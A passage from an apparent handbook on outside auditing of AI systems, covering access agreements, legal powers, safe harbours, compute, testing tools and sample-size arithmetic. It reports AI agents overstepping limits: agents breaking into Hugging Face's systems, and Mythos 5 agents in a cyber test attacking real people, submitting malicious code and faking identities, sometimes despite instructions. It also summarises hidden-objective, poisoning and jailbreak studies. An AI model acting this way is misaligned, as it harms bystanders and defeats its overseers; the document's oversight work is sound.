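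Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, ran the other experiment for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to chase high scores from the software that graded it, even where that software rewarded silly things, such as chocolate in recipes. Then they asked four teams to work out what was odd about the model. The three teams with the weights and training data found the hidden aim. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. Four teams are too few to prove much. The successful teams relied partly on searching the training data, so the result supports giving auditors access to records as well as weights.

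Companies object that white-box access could let someone steal the weights. Casper and colleagues answer that the weights don't have to leave the company, because testers can send commands to its computers or work on its premises. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), by Jacob Charnock and colleagues, refines the scheme by separating how much of the model a tester can reach, how much she is told about it, and how long she has. This is an improvement because a company can grant one of these generously while restricting the other two.

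The fraud score is much simpler. White-box access to a small statistical model may mean little more than a list of its inputs and their weights, which the unit's statistician could read without special tools.

### Voluntary agreement: AISI in autumn 2026

Companies gave outsiders early access for years without any law requiring it. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates the company's support for independent tests of unreleased models to GPT-4. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, that the British and American government institutes and three independent laboratories had worked with it on such tests (*Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access also let the American institute learn how ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its user, was built,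 and the institute then attacked the released version.

Britain gained especially broad access under this system. In August 2026 its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in an interview that no other country outside the United States had access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies (IBTimes UK, *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*).

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, less than three months after the American export restrictions on its predecessor. AISI had not tested it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* calls this the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of testing before a release, and cites a Financial Times report that similar American organisations got access. British officials told the newspaper they feared a "wider protectionist shift". The Cabinet Office replied that AISI had tested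 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before.

ITPro quotes a letter from AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business and trade committee. De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that AISI spoke to Anthropic and other companies daily and had long-standing arrangements to test their models. So Anthropic had applied the same restriction to AISI as to other organisations outside the US, despite nearly three years of cooperation.

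On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two more GPT-6 models. The same day, Prime Minister Andy Burnham met President Trump in New York, during a trip in which he promoted AISI as a leader in AI safety. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, while others played down its importance.

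A senior American official explained to Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official also said "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The security reason makes some sense for a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software, because defenders need time to repair them. But lending a model to an allied government's testers is very different from releasing it. The claim about past policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's early test of Astra, unless American testers had already finished with that model.

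The White House made a request, and Anthropic appears to have complied, though the press reports mention no legal order. A company that needs its own government's goodwill may treat a request almost as an instruction, so a government that was not a party to AISI's agreements could suspend them by asking.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) describes this as a softer stance on international safety work. It also reports that Trump's new AI task force had said two days earlier that developers must report security incidents. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count of 17 days runs from the first press report to the second, and the dates of the request and its withdrawal are not public. The wait for Mythos 5.1 had already lasted 40 days.

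Narayan later confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not list them all. He told reporters that countries that rely on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in The Indian Express.

### Legal power

The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can require a provider to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if the Commission suspects a risk across the whole EU, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through the provider's interface or by other technical means. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up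 to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers have been usable for only a few months, and their effect will depend on the people using them. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) contrasts AISI's speed and skill with the EU's ability to enforce. It reports that technology specialists at the EU's AI Office worked on contracts renewed yearly for up to six years, and that the office still had no lead scientific adviser by April 2026.

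The law also covers only models that a company puts on the European market. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the Commission probably could not have demanded access to it in September.

The AI Act gives independent researchers no access rights, but the Digital Services Act gives them access to data from very large online platforms and search engines. Under Article 40, researchers can study a platform's public data if they meet certain conditions, such as independence from commercial interests. Since 29 October 2025 they have also been able to apply for internal data to study risks to the public in the EU. They apply through a national regulator, which checks their affiliation, funding and data security. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes to the request because it does not have the data or because sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets.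 A researcher could use this right to study how a platform's recommendation system treats teenagers, but not to examine a frontier model that no such platform uses.

The first enforcement came on 5 December 2025, when the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act. One was that X had forbidden researchers to collect public posts automatically and had needlessly obstructed those who applied for data. The Commission had opened the case in December 2023, so researchers waited almost two years for a decision. In October 2025, the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made access to public data too burdensome.

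Britain has promised legal change more than once. Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) reports that the government said in January 2025 it would put AISI on a statutory footing, though the aim was to strengthen voluntary cooperation. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that a parliamentary committee found in September 2026 that regulators still had no power to test AI systems before release.

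Two months later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory access to models among ten gaps in British law. It wants a bill in the next session and a regulator separate from AISI, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. A separate regulator could help AISI get access, because companies may speak more freely to testers who cannot punish them. But the committee acknowledges that most leading models come from American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would give companies that want British customers a reason to cooperate. It would have less leverage over models that are not sold there, such as Mythos 5.1.

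### Contract

A public body that buys an AI system can put inspection rights in the contract. It has the most bargaining power before signing, when several suppliers are still competing for the work.

The Houston school district had no such right when it judged its teachers by scores from a private company's secret formula. Neither the teachers nor the district could check the calculation. The teachers' union sued, arguing that this denied teachers due process. In 2017 a federal judge allowed that claim to go forward, and the district settled by agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

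The City of Amsterdam drafted standard clauses for buying algorithms, and these became the basis of model clauses that the European Commission publishes for public buyers. The current version, from March 2025, obliges the supplier to cooperate with audits. A buyer still has to fill in the details. When the invented benefits agency renews its fraud-score contract, it could require the consultancy to:

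- run up to 20,000 test cases of the agency's choosing through the live version, and return the scores within ten working days;
- show the inputs and their weights to any auditor the agency names, under a confidentiality agreement;
- keep every version for three years, so that an auditor can reconstruct an old decision;
- impose the same duties on its subcontractors.

Bidders will charge for this, and some may withdraw. The agency should also expect less access from its letter-drafting supplier, a software firm that rents frontier model A and has never seen its internals. The agency could reasonably ask the supplier for a fixed version of the model and a month's notice before any change.

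### Access without permission

Outside researchers can run some checks without the developer's agreement. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, opened ChatGPT accounts for invented 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. Its researchers then sent the same 60 prompts 20 times through OpenAI's interface for developers and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. That interface can behave differently from the app a child would use, so the 53% is not an estimate of how often children see harmful responses.

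Users can also donate their own data. Wenting Zhao and colleagues (2024) collected a million conversations for *WildChat* by offering people free access to ChatGPT in return for consent to publish what they typed. Nobody outside OpenAI could otherwise have seen so many real conversations, although people who accept the offer are not typical users.

Freedom of information requests can reveal even more when a government owns the system. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports obtained Rotterdam's welfare fraud model and the data behind it, and published their analysis with WIRED in 2023. The model used 315 inputs. The reporters changed them one at a time and found that being a woman or speaking poor Dutch raised a person's risk score. They had white-box access to a system very like the benefits agency's without needing a testing agreement.

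Leaks sometimes reveal information that no request would, but the source may lose her job. A leaked file can also be genuine and still misleading, because the person who leaked it chose what to copy.

Collecting data without permission carries legal risks. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in July 2023 over its reports on hate speech. X alleged that the group had scraped posts in breach of X's terms and used someone else's login to reach data held by Brandwatch, an analysis firm. It sought tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish CCDH for its speech. He did not rule that scraping was lawful, so other researchers cannot rely on the case to defend it. X appealed. In December 2025 the US State Department announced visa restrictions against five Europeans, including CCDH's chief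 executive, Imran Ahmed. He lives in the United States, and a judge temporarily blocked his detention.

A company may not need to sue to stop a study. In 2021 the Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch was studying Instagram with data from about 1,500 volunteers. It ended the project after Facebook said the study broke the company's terms, and no court considered whether the study had done so.

American criminal law is somewhat more permissive about test accounts. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination with fake job-seeker accounts. A federal court held that merely breaking a website's terms of service is not a crime under the main computer misuse law. A company can still close the accounts or bring a civil claim.

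In March 2024, researchers asked AI companies for a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish good-faith testing. ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* describes their fear of losing accounts or facing legal action. 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell'AI* reports that the terms of several leading companies could rule out such research, and that researchers had no formal way to appeal a suspension. A researcher who uses the same account for all her work may avoid a test that could get it suspended, even if she doubts the company would sue.

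Under the proposal, companies would give legal protection by promising not to sue researchers who follow rules on privacy and responsible disclosure. They would give technical protection by promising not to suspend those researchers' accounts, perhaps by letting universities vouch for them. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that speakers at an October 2024 workshop broadly supported both protections.

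Criminals might claim the safe harbour by calling themselves researchers. Companies could exclude most of them by protecting only people who reported what they found and avoided harm, though a company cannot always tell in time. A company's promise also does not bind prosecutors or other injured parties. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but someone testing a hiring system for bias may not count as a security researcher. Companies should still adopt the safe harbour, because it places little burden on them and protects people who are already doing the work.

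### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. Evaluators with this access could follow a model through training, whereas AISI normally sees it shortly before release. Later that month six companies signed a White House accord pledging to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, among other commitments, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord did not specify what the evaluators would see.

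Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI firm owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In October, Anthropic was still working out Faculty's access, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic pays for the work and already had a joint business with Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts these ties with an open letter from evaluators who oppose such arrangements.

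OpenAI had tried the idea on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them, and they used OpenAI laptops that never left the building (CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*).

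The two groups also investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI planned a two-day visit, but the researchers noticed gaps in the data, and the work grew to six days over three visits. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If OpenAI had held the researchers to two days, they would have had to rely on the incomplete set.

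On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company describes "deep access" that includes source code, training data and partly trained versions of models. The terms vary a good deal:

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice; six people for four months | Agreed models, periods and questions; staff whom OpenAI selects |
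| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type; METR sets its own priorities within it | One run; scope of a second assessment not settled |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own safety tests; about six weeks, with a longer follow-up planned for 2027 | Selected models and documents; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

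According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it agreed not to withhold data merely because they were unfavourable.

Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that only two assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors may ask to meet other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites METR's own standard from October,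 which was access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. The blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but notes that none will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

The critics are right that this is not employee-like access, and the Hugging Face break-in shows why the difference matters. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the agents had communicated between test runs that were supposed to be separate, and engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its importance until July. An assessor confined to one run and an agreed period could easily have missed the connection, while a curious employee could have looked at the other runs. Still, the assessors will see training data and monitoring records that pre-release testers seldom see, and no law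 forced OpenAI to share these records and data.

By the end of November Burnham wanted other governments to agree that independent experts should be able to assess how well companies manage risks (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). Someone will have to write the terms for these assessments whether or not he gets a treaty.

### Minimum terms for an access agreement

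A checker negotiating with a provider should ask for at least these:

- The agreement names the models, versions and safeguard settings the checker will get, and how long before release. A promise of access to "leading models" would leave room to omit the next Mythos 5.1.
- The testing period starts when the checker confirms that the data are complete.
- The checker can follow evidence to other models, records or dates by written request, and the provider answers within five working days.
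- The provider can withhold material only on listed grounds, never because it is unfavourable. It explains each refusal in writing, and the checker may publish the fact that it refused.
- Employees can speak to the checker in private and without prior approval, and the provider may not punish them for it.
- If a government asks the provider to delay or end access, the provider tells the checker at once unless the law forbids it. The checker can finish analysing the data it already holds.
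- The provider keeps the tested version for at least a year so that someone else can repeat the test.
- The provider will not sue the checker or close its ordinary accounts over work done under the agreement.
- The checker contains the models it runs, protects the data, and gives the provider a fixed time to repair a dangerous flaw before describing it in public.
- The checker decides what it concludes.

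A small organisation will rarely get all ten terms. It should hold out longest for the right to publish refusals, which places almost no burden on an honest provider and lets readers judge how much the missing terms matter.

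## Computing power, tools and open models for public use

A checker with access still needs computers and software, and how much she needs depends on the job. Testing a model through its provider's interface takes little more than a laptop, because the model runs on the provider's machines. To run an open-weight model herself, she needs a few specialised chips. Training models to study how a behaviour arises can take hundreds or thousands.

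Most of these chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), and a GPU hour is one GPU running for one hour. The estimates below assume a rental price of $2.50 per GPU hour, though prices vary a good deal.

| Job | Example | Computing | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test through the provider's interface | 10,000 short questions | A laptop | $150 in fees |
| Run an open-weight model | 70 billion parameters, for a week | 2 chips, about 340 GPU hours | $850 |
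| Run a very large open-weight model | 1 trillion parameters, for a week | 16 chips, about 2,700 GPU hours | $6,700 |
| Train a small model for an experiment | 13 billion parameters | About 19,000 GPU hours | $47,000 |
| Train a large model from scratch | 70 billion parameters | About 6 million GPU hours | $15 million |

The fees are based on 500 tokens (fragments of words) in each question and each answer, at $5 per million tokens sent and $25 per million received. Tests in which a model works alone for hours, such as the simulated network attacks at £65 an attempt, cost far more.

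Memory determines how many chips it takes to run a model. A model's parameters, or weights, usually take up two bytes each, so 70 billion of them take up 140 gigabytes, which just fits on two 80-gigabyte chips. The trillion-parameter estimate assumes a compressed version with one byte per parameter.

A common rule of thumb estimates the calculations needed to train a model as six times its number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens therefore needs about 2 × 10²² calculations. If a GPU performs 300 trillion calculations a second in practice, training takes about 19,000 GPU hours. Comparing models trained with and without certain documents takes at least two such runs, and preferably several of each kind, because chance alone can make two training runs differ.

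### Public supercomputers

Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful supercomputer, opened in Bristol in July 2025. It has 5,448 GPUs, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. The university's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* gives its cost as £225 million and reports that about 1,000 projects used it in the first year. Every call for applications attracted more demand than the machine could meet.

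Researchers from any British organisation can apply for up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months, and small and medium-sized firms can apply for up to 20,000, according to the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. Awards of 50,000 to 1.4 million hours go to priority areas of science such as nuclear fusion and medical research. A study of whether chatbots deceive their users doesn't obviously fit any of these areas. The 10,000 hours are plenty for examining a downloaded model, but only about half of what is needed to train the 13-billion-parameter model in the table. UKRI, the national research funder, states that the hours come without money, so applicants have to find salaries elsewhere.

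Start-ups in the UK government's Sovereign AI fund can get much more, with awards of up to a million GPU hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

There seems to be no public breakdown of how much of Isambard-AI's time goes to checking AI systems. Two of the ten projects the University of Bristol picked for the anniversary were about AI security, and both involved AISI. In one, Geodesic Research trained models from scratch on data that included invented stories and news about AI. Stories about bad machines made the models more deceptive, while stories about good ones made them less so, even when they made up only 0.1% of the data. In the other, AISI, Anthropic and The Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden weakness in models of very different sizes. The university probably picked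 the projects for variety, so they are weak evidence of the share of computing time spent on such work.

Reserving a share of computing time for checkers would take little from other users. Isambard-AI could supply about 48 million GPU hours a year if it ran without a break. Two per cent of that is about 950,000 hours, slightly less than one start-up in the Sovereign AI fund can receive.

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pools computing time, data and software from government agencies and companies. Researchers, teachers, students and small businesses can apply to use them. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NAIRR served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre, which will run a shared portal and help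 users.

NAIRR's current size is hard to establish. *The NAIRR Pilot*, a 2024 paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, estimated that the first machines equalled about 5,000 H100s, a leading AI chip of the time. But 87.5% of that capacity came from one supercomputer, Summit, which was due to retire that October. The NSF has since announced a gift of a million GPU hours from Voltage Park, equal to about 114 chips running for a year. Red Hat Research Quarterly puts private contributions at about $100 million. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the founding contributors, so a researcher could use a company's donated resources to check that same company.

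The NAIRR Pilot's first call emphasized testing AI systems, making them easier to interpret and protecting them from attack. Two years later, NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* put more weight on growth and competitiveness. One of its five featured projects studied how attackers could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code, but NAIRR, like Isambard-AI, does not seem to publish the share of computing hours that goes to such work. Small watchdogs also seldom apply. *One Year In*, by OpenMined, a non-profit partner in the pilot, reports that 69% of requests came from leading research universities and 5% from non-profits.

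The EU has 19 "AI factories" in 16 countries, a €2.6 billion investment in supercomputers and the staff who help people use them. EuroHPC JU (2026), which runs the EU's shared supercomputers, has fast access routes that put start-ups and other small companies first. It says a separate call for science also accepts public authorities, so an audit office with a research project could apply. The EU also plans up to seven much larger "gigafactories". The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* gives an investment target of over €30 billion. The gigafactories won't help people who check AI systems soon, because the organisers have moved the deadlines for bids to December 2026 and February 2027.

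California's public computing cluster, CalCompute, is still a plan. *CA SB53*, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, provides for a consortium to design it and report by January 2027. The consortium cannot form until legislators fund it, and they had not done so as of May 2026, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project.

### Shared tools

Checkers can save months of work by sharing software. In May 2024 AISI released Inspect, its framework for testing language models, for anyone to use free of charge. Suppose the invented benefits agency wants to know whether its public chatbot gives correct advice. As UK AISI's *Inspect* explains, the test would have three main parts:

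1. The dataset is a table of questions, each with a correct answer or guidance for grading. An experienced caseworker could write it.
2. The solver sends each question to the model and collects the answer. It can also ask the model to reason in steps, criticise its first attempt or use tools such as a web browser.
3. The scorer compares each answer with the correct one, either by matching text or by having another model grade it.

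Inspect saves a log of the questions, answers and scores for others to examine. A tester can run the same test on a commercial model or a downloaded one by changing one setting, so the agency could reuse it to choose a replacement for model A. If the model writes and runs programs, Inspect can confine them to a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits any damage they do. Inspect would be little use for checking the fraud score, which does not come from a language model.

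More than 240 people have contributed code to Inspect, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. METR built its testing platform on Inspect, and Apollo Research dropped its in-house framework for Inspect after a three-month trial. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, has over 200 ready-made tests. Its maintainers list AISI, the American testing centre and METR among its users in *Inspect Evals*, a page on the charitable funding site Manifund.

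The *Playbook* also covers equipment that a new unit might forget to budget for, such as a secure place to run untrusted code and a system for tracking each team's spending on calls to providers. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some of the code for this too. AISI says another of its free tools, optstop, ends a test once the estimate is precise enough.

If four institutions share questions and a scorer, a mistake in the scorer will affect all four results. At least one of them should write its own questions and grade a sample by hand.

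Inspect tests what a model does. Researchers can study the internal calculations behind an answer with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an NSF-funded service at Northeastern University. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) describes how it works. A researcher writes her experiment on her own computer with NNsight, a free extension of the programming library PyTorch. NNsight sends the instructions to NDIF, which already has a large open model loaded. NDIF runs the model, reads or alters the internal values she specified, and returns the results.

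For example, she might give the model two loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, look for the internal values that differ between the two runs, and copy them from one run into the other. If the decision changes, she has found part of the calculation through which the applicant's sex affects the decision.

NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B among the available models. The model's 405 billion parameters take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a researcher hosting it herself would need at least eleven 80-gigabyte chips. NDIF lets many users share one copy. It cannot show researchers the internals of the models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because their owners offer only black-box access.

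### What fully open models add

Llama's weights are public, but Meta has not released the data it trained the model on. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, has published several generations of its OLMo models since 2024, along with their training data, code and partly trained versions. In September 2025, the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the country's national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters. They published the code and documented how to reconstruct the training data, about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages.

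When an OLMo model gives a wrong medical answer, Ai2's OLMoTrace tool can search the training data for long passages that match the answer word for word. A match gives researchers a place to start looking, though it doesn't prove that the passage caused the answer. Researchers can also check whether a test question was in the training data, and compare partly trained versions of the model to find when a behaviour first appeared.

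Training a model again without some of the data gives stronger evidence. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues from the non-profit EleutherAI, AISI and other organisations trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, with and without documents on dangerous biology. The models trained without the documents largely resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the subject, whereas some models trained to forget such knowledge had recovered it in as few as 16 steps. The models trained on the filtered data could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so a company that filters its data needs other safeguards too.

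Such findings carry over to closed frontier models to varying degrees. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of odd characters that made a chatbot answer harmful requests, then tried the strings on closed models. The strings worked on Google's PaLM 2 in 66% of cases but on Anthropic's Claude 2 in only about 2%. A checker can test this kind of carry-over cheaply through the provider's interface, but can't confirm an explanation of a closed model's internals that way. Scale is another uncertainty. The largest model in the study of 250 malicious documents had 13 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show whether the same number of documents would be enough for a much larger model.

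Open models also lag behind closed ones in ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had been about three months behind on average since 2023. That figure comes from an index of many benchmarks, and the gap can look larger on long tasks, as it did when Kimi K3 attempted the simulated network attack. Fully open models are further behind. Apertus's developers described it as roughly comparable to the Llama 3 models Meta released in 2024, so researchers cannot use it to study abilities that only the newest models have.

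### A public model or more checkers?

People who want a public model argue that a country learns how AI works by building it. The UK-LLM project is training models in Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish, and has used more than half a million GPU hours on Isambard-AI. Its researchers are learning how much models memorise from their training data. A public model also stays available if a foreign government cuts off access to commercial ones, and a hospital can use it without sending patients' records abroad.

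Few of these benefits help anyone check the AI systems that people already use. An auditor with full access to Apertus, the Swiss model, still could not find out why ChatGPT gave a teenager harmful advice. On the assumptions above, the final training run of a model the size of Apertus would cost about $15 million, excluding salaries, failed attempts and the next version. The same money would fund the twelve-person audit unit for about seven years, excluding computing.

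A country can get several of the advantages for much less money. It could run a downloaded 70-billion-parameter model all year on two rented chips for about $44,000, which would give the benefits agency a fallback for drafting letters. People who train small models for experiments learn how training works and can answer questions about safety. A country could also pay its researchers to test and improve Apertus or OLMo instead of building a new model.

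Most governments should therefore fund people to check AI systems before they fund a new public model. The case for a new model is strongest in a country whose language existing models handle badly. Its government should publish the training data and set aside money for people outside the project to test the model.

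## Carrying out a check, with sample sizes and costs

Suppose the audit office's new unit decides to check the benefits agency's public chatbot. Claimants ask it questions such as how long they have to appeal against a decision, and someone given the wrong deadline may lose the right to appeal. The unit has staff, access and Inspect, AISI's free testing software, and now needs a result that the agency's managers can't easily dismiss.

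AISI's cybersecurity test of July 2026 is a useful real case to compare with this invented one, partly because it went wrong in public. AISI asked AI agents to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. In the worst run, an agent using Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

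### The decision and the threshold

The unit should start with the decision the check will inform. Here the agency must decide whether the chatbot should keep answering questions about appeals or pass them to the call centre. Say it receives 20,000 such questions a year, and call-centre staff give a wrong deadline in 1% of calls. A 1% error threshold for the chatbot is then reasonable. At that rate, 200 people a year would be misinformed.

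Before running the test, the unit should write down a rule that the chatbot will stop answering appeals questions unless the test shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of its answers give a wrong deadline. The agency's director should sign it. Otherwise a manager who sees a result of 1.4% can raise the threshold to 2%, and a unit that wants publicity can lower it.

AISI had no such rule for what it found, because it was comparing a new simulated network with an existing one. Its staff had to decide afterwards what counted as unsanctioned. They catalogued 19 actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained activity, and another team might have divided the same events into 12 actions or 30. The number of runs with at least one such action is therefore a steadier measure. An unexpected finding can matter a great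 deal, but estimating how often the behaviour occurs requires a second, planned test.

### Choosing the tasks

The unit should take most of its questions from the chatbot's logs and leave the spelling mistakes in. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe how their organisation, Forum AI, builds its tests by combining real users' questions with expert-written questions that probe weak points and artificial ones that fill gaps. Forum AI aims to keep 65% of the questions the same from one round to the next so that results stay comparable, and it locks the core set before each run.

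Someone also has to confirm that each task has a right answer. A broken task wastes money in an ordinary test, and in a test of agents it can also change the behaviour under study. In some of UK AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that the task had no solution within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, though some agents broke them even with correct instructions. A person or a simple program should therefore complete every task by the intended route before a model tries it.

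Asking a model what it would do costs much less than watching it, but the answers can be misleading. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's July incident in a simulation and edited the summary of earlier work from which Mythos 5 resumed its task. Some edits stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. As the researchers added more edits, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. Yet with 16 edits it still continued the attack in every sample. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples. The audit unit should therefore send the chatbot claimants' questions rather than ask it whether it knows the appeal rules.

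### How many runs

If a system fails at a true rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs show no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So 100 runs without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate. By the same formula, it takes about 2,995 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 failure at least once.

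For the chatbot, 299 correct answers out of 299 would satisfy the 1% rule. But a test of that size would reject most good chatbots, since even one with a true error rate of 0.5% would probably make a mistake somewhere. A larger test can allow a few errors and still meet the rule:

| Questions | Most wrong answers allowed | Chance that a chatbot with a 0.5% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% |
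| 1,000 | 4 | 44% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 79% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 92% |

The unit chooses 3,000 questions. A chatbot with an error rate of exactly 1% would have less than a 5% chance of passing at any of these sample sizes, so the extra questions protect the supplier from an unfair result more than they protect claimants.

All of this assumes that the runs are independent. If the unit wrote 150 questions and asked each one 20 times, it would have 3,000 answers, but they would not be independent, because a chatbot will tend to repeat the same mistake each time it is asked the same question. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent answers by dividing the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of times each question is asked and *r* is the correlation between answers to the same question, from 0 to 1. With 20 repeats and a correlation of 0.3, the 3,000 answers provide about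 as much information as 450 independent ones.

The unit also needs a rule for when to stop testing. A tester who checks the score every hundred questions and stops as soon as it looks good will pass too many bad systems. It is much safer to stop once the estimate is precise enough, as the AI Security Institute's optstop tool does, provided the tester sets the required precision beforehand.

### Reading AISI's numbers

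Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%. A 95% interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. Wilson's method, which works well with small counts, gives 4.5% to 14.4% here. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5, so it is possible to separate the models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
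|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | up to 6.6% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

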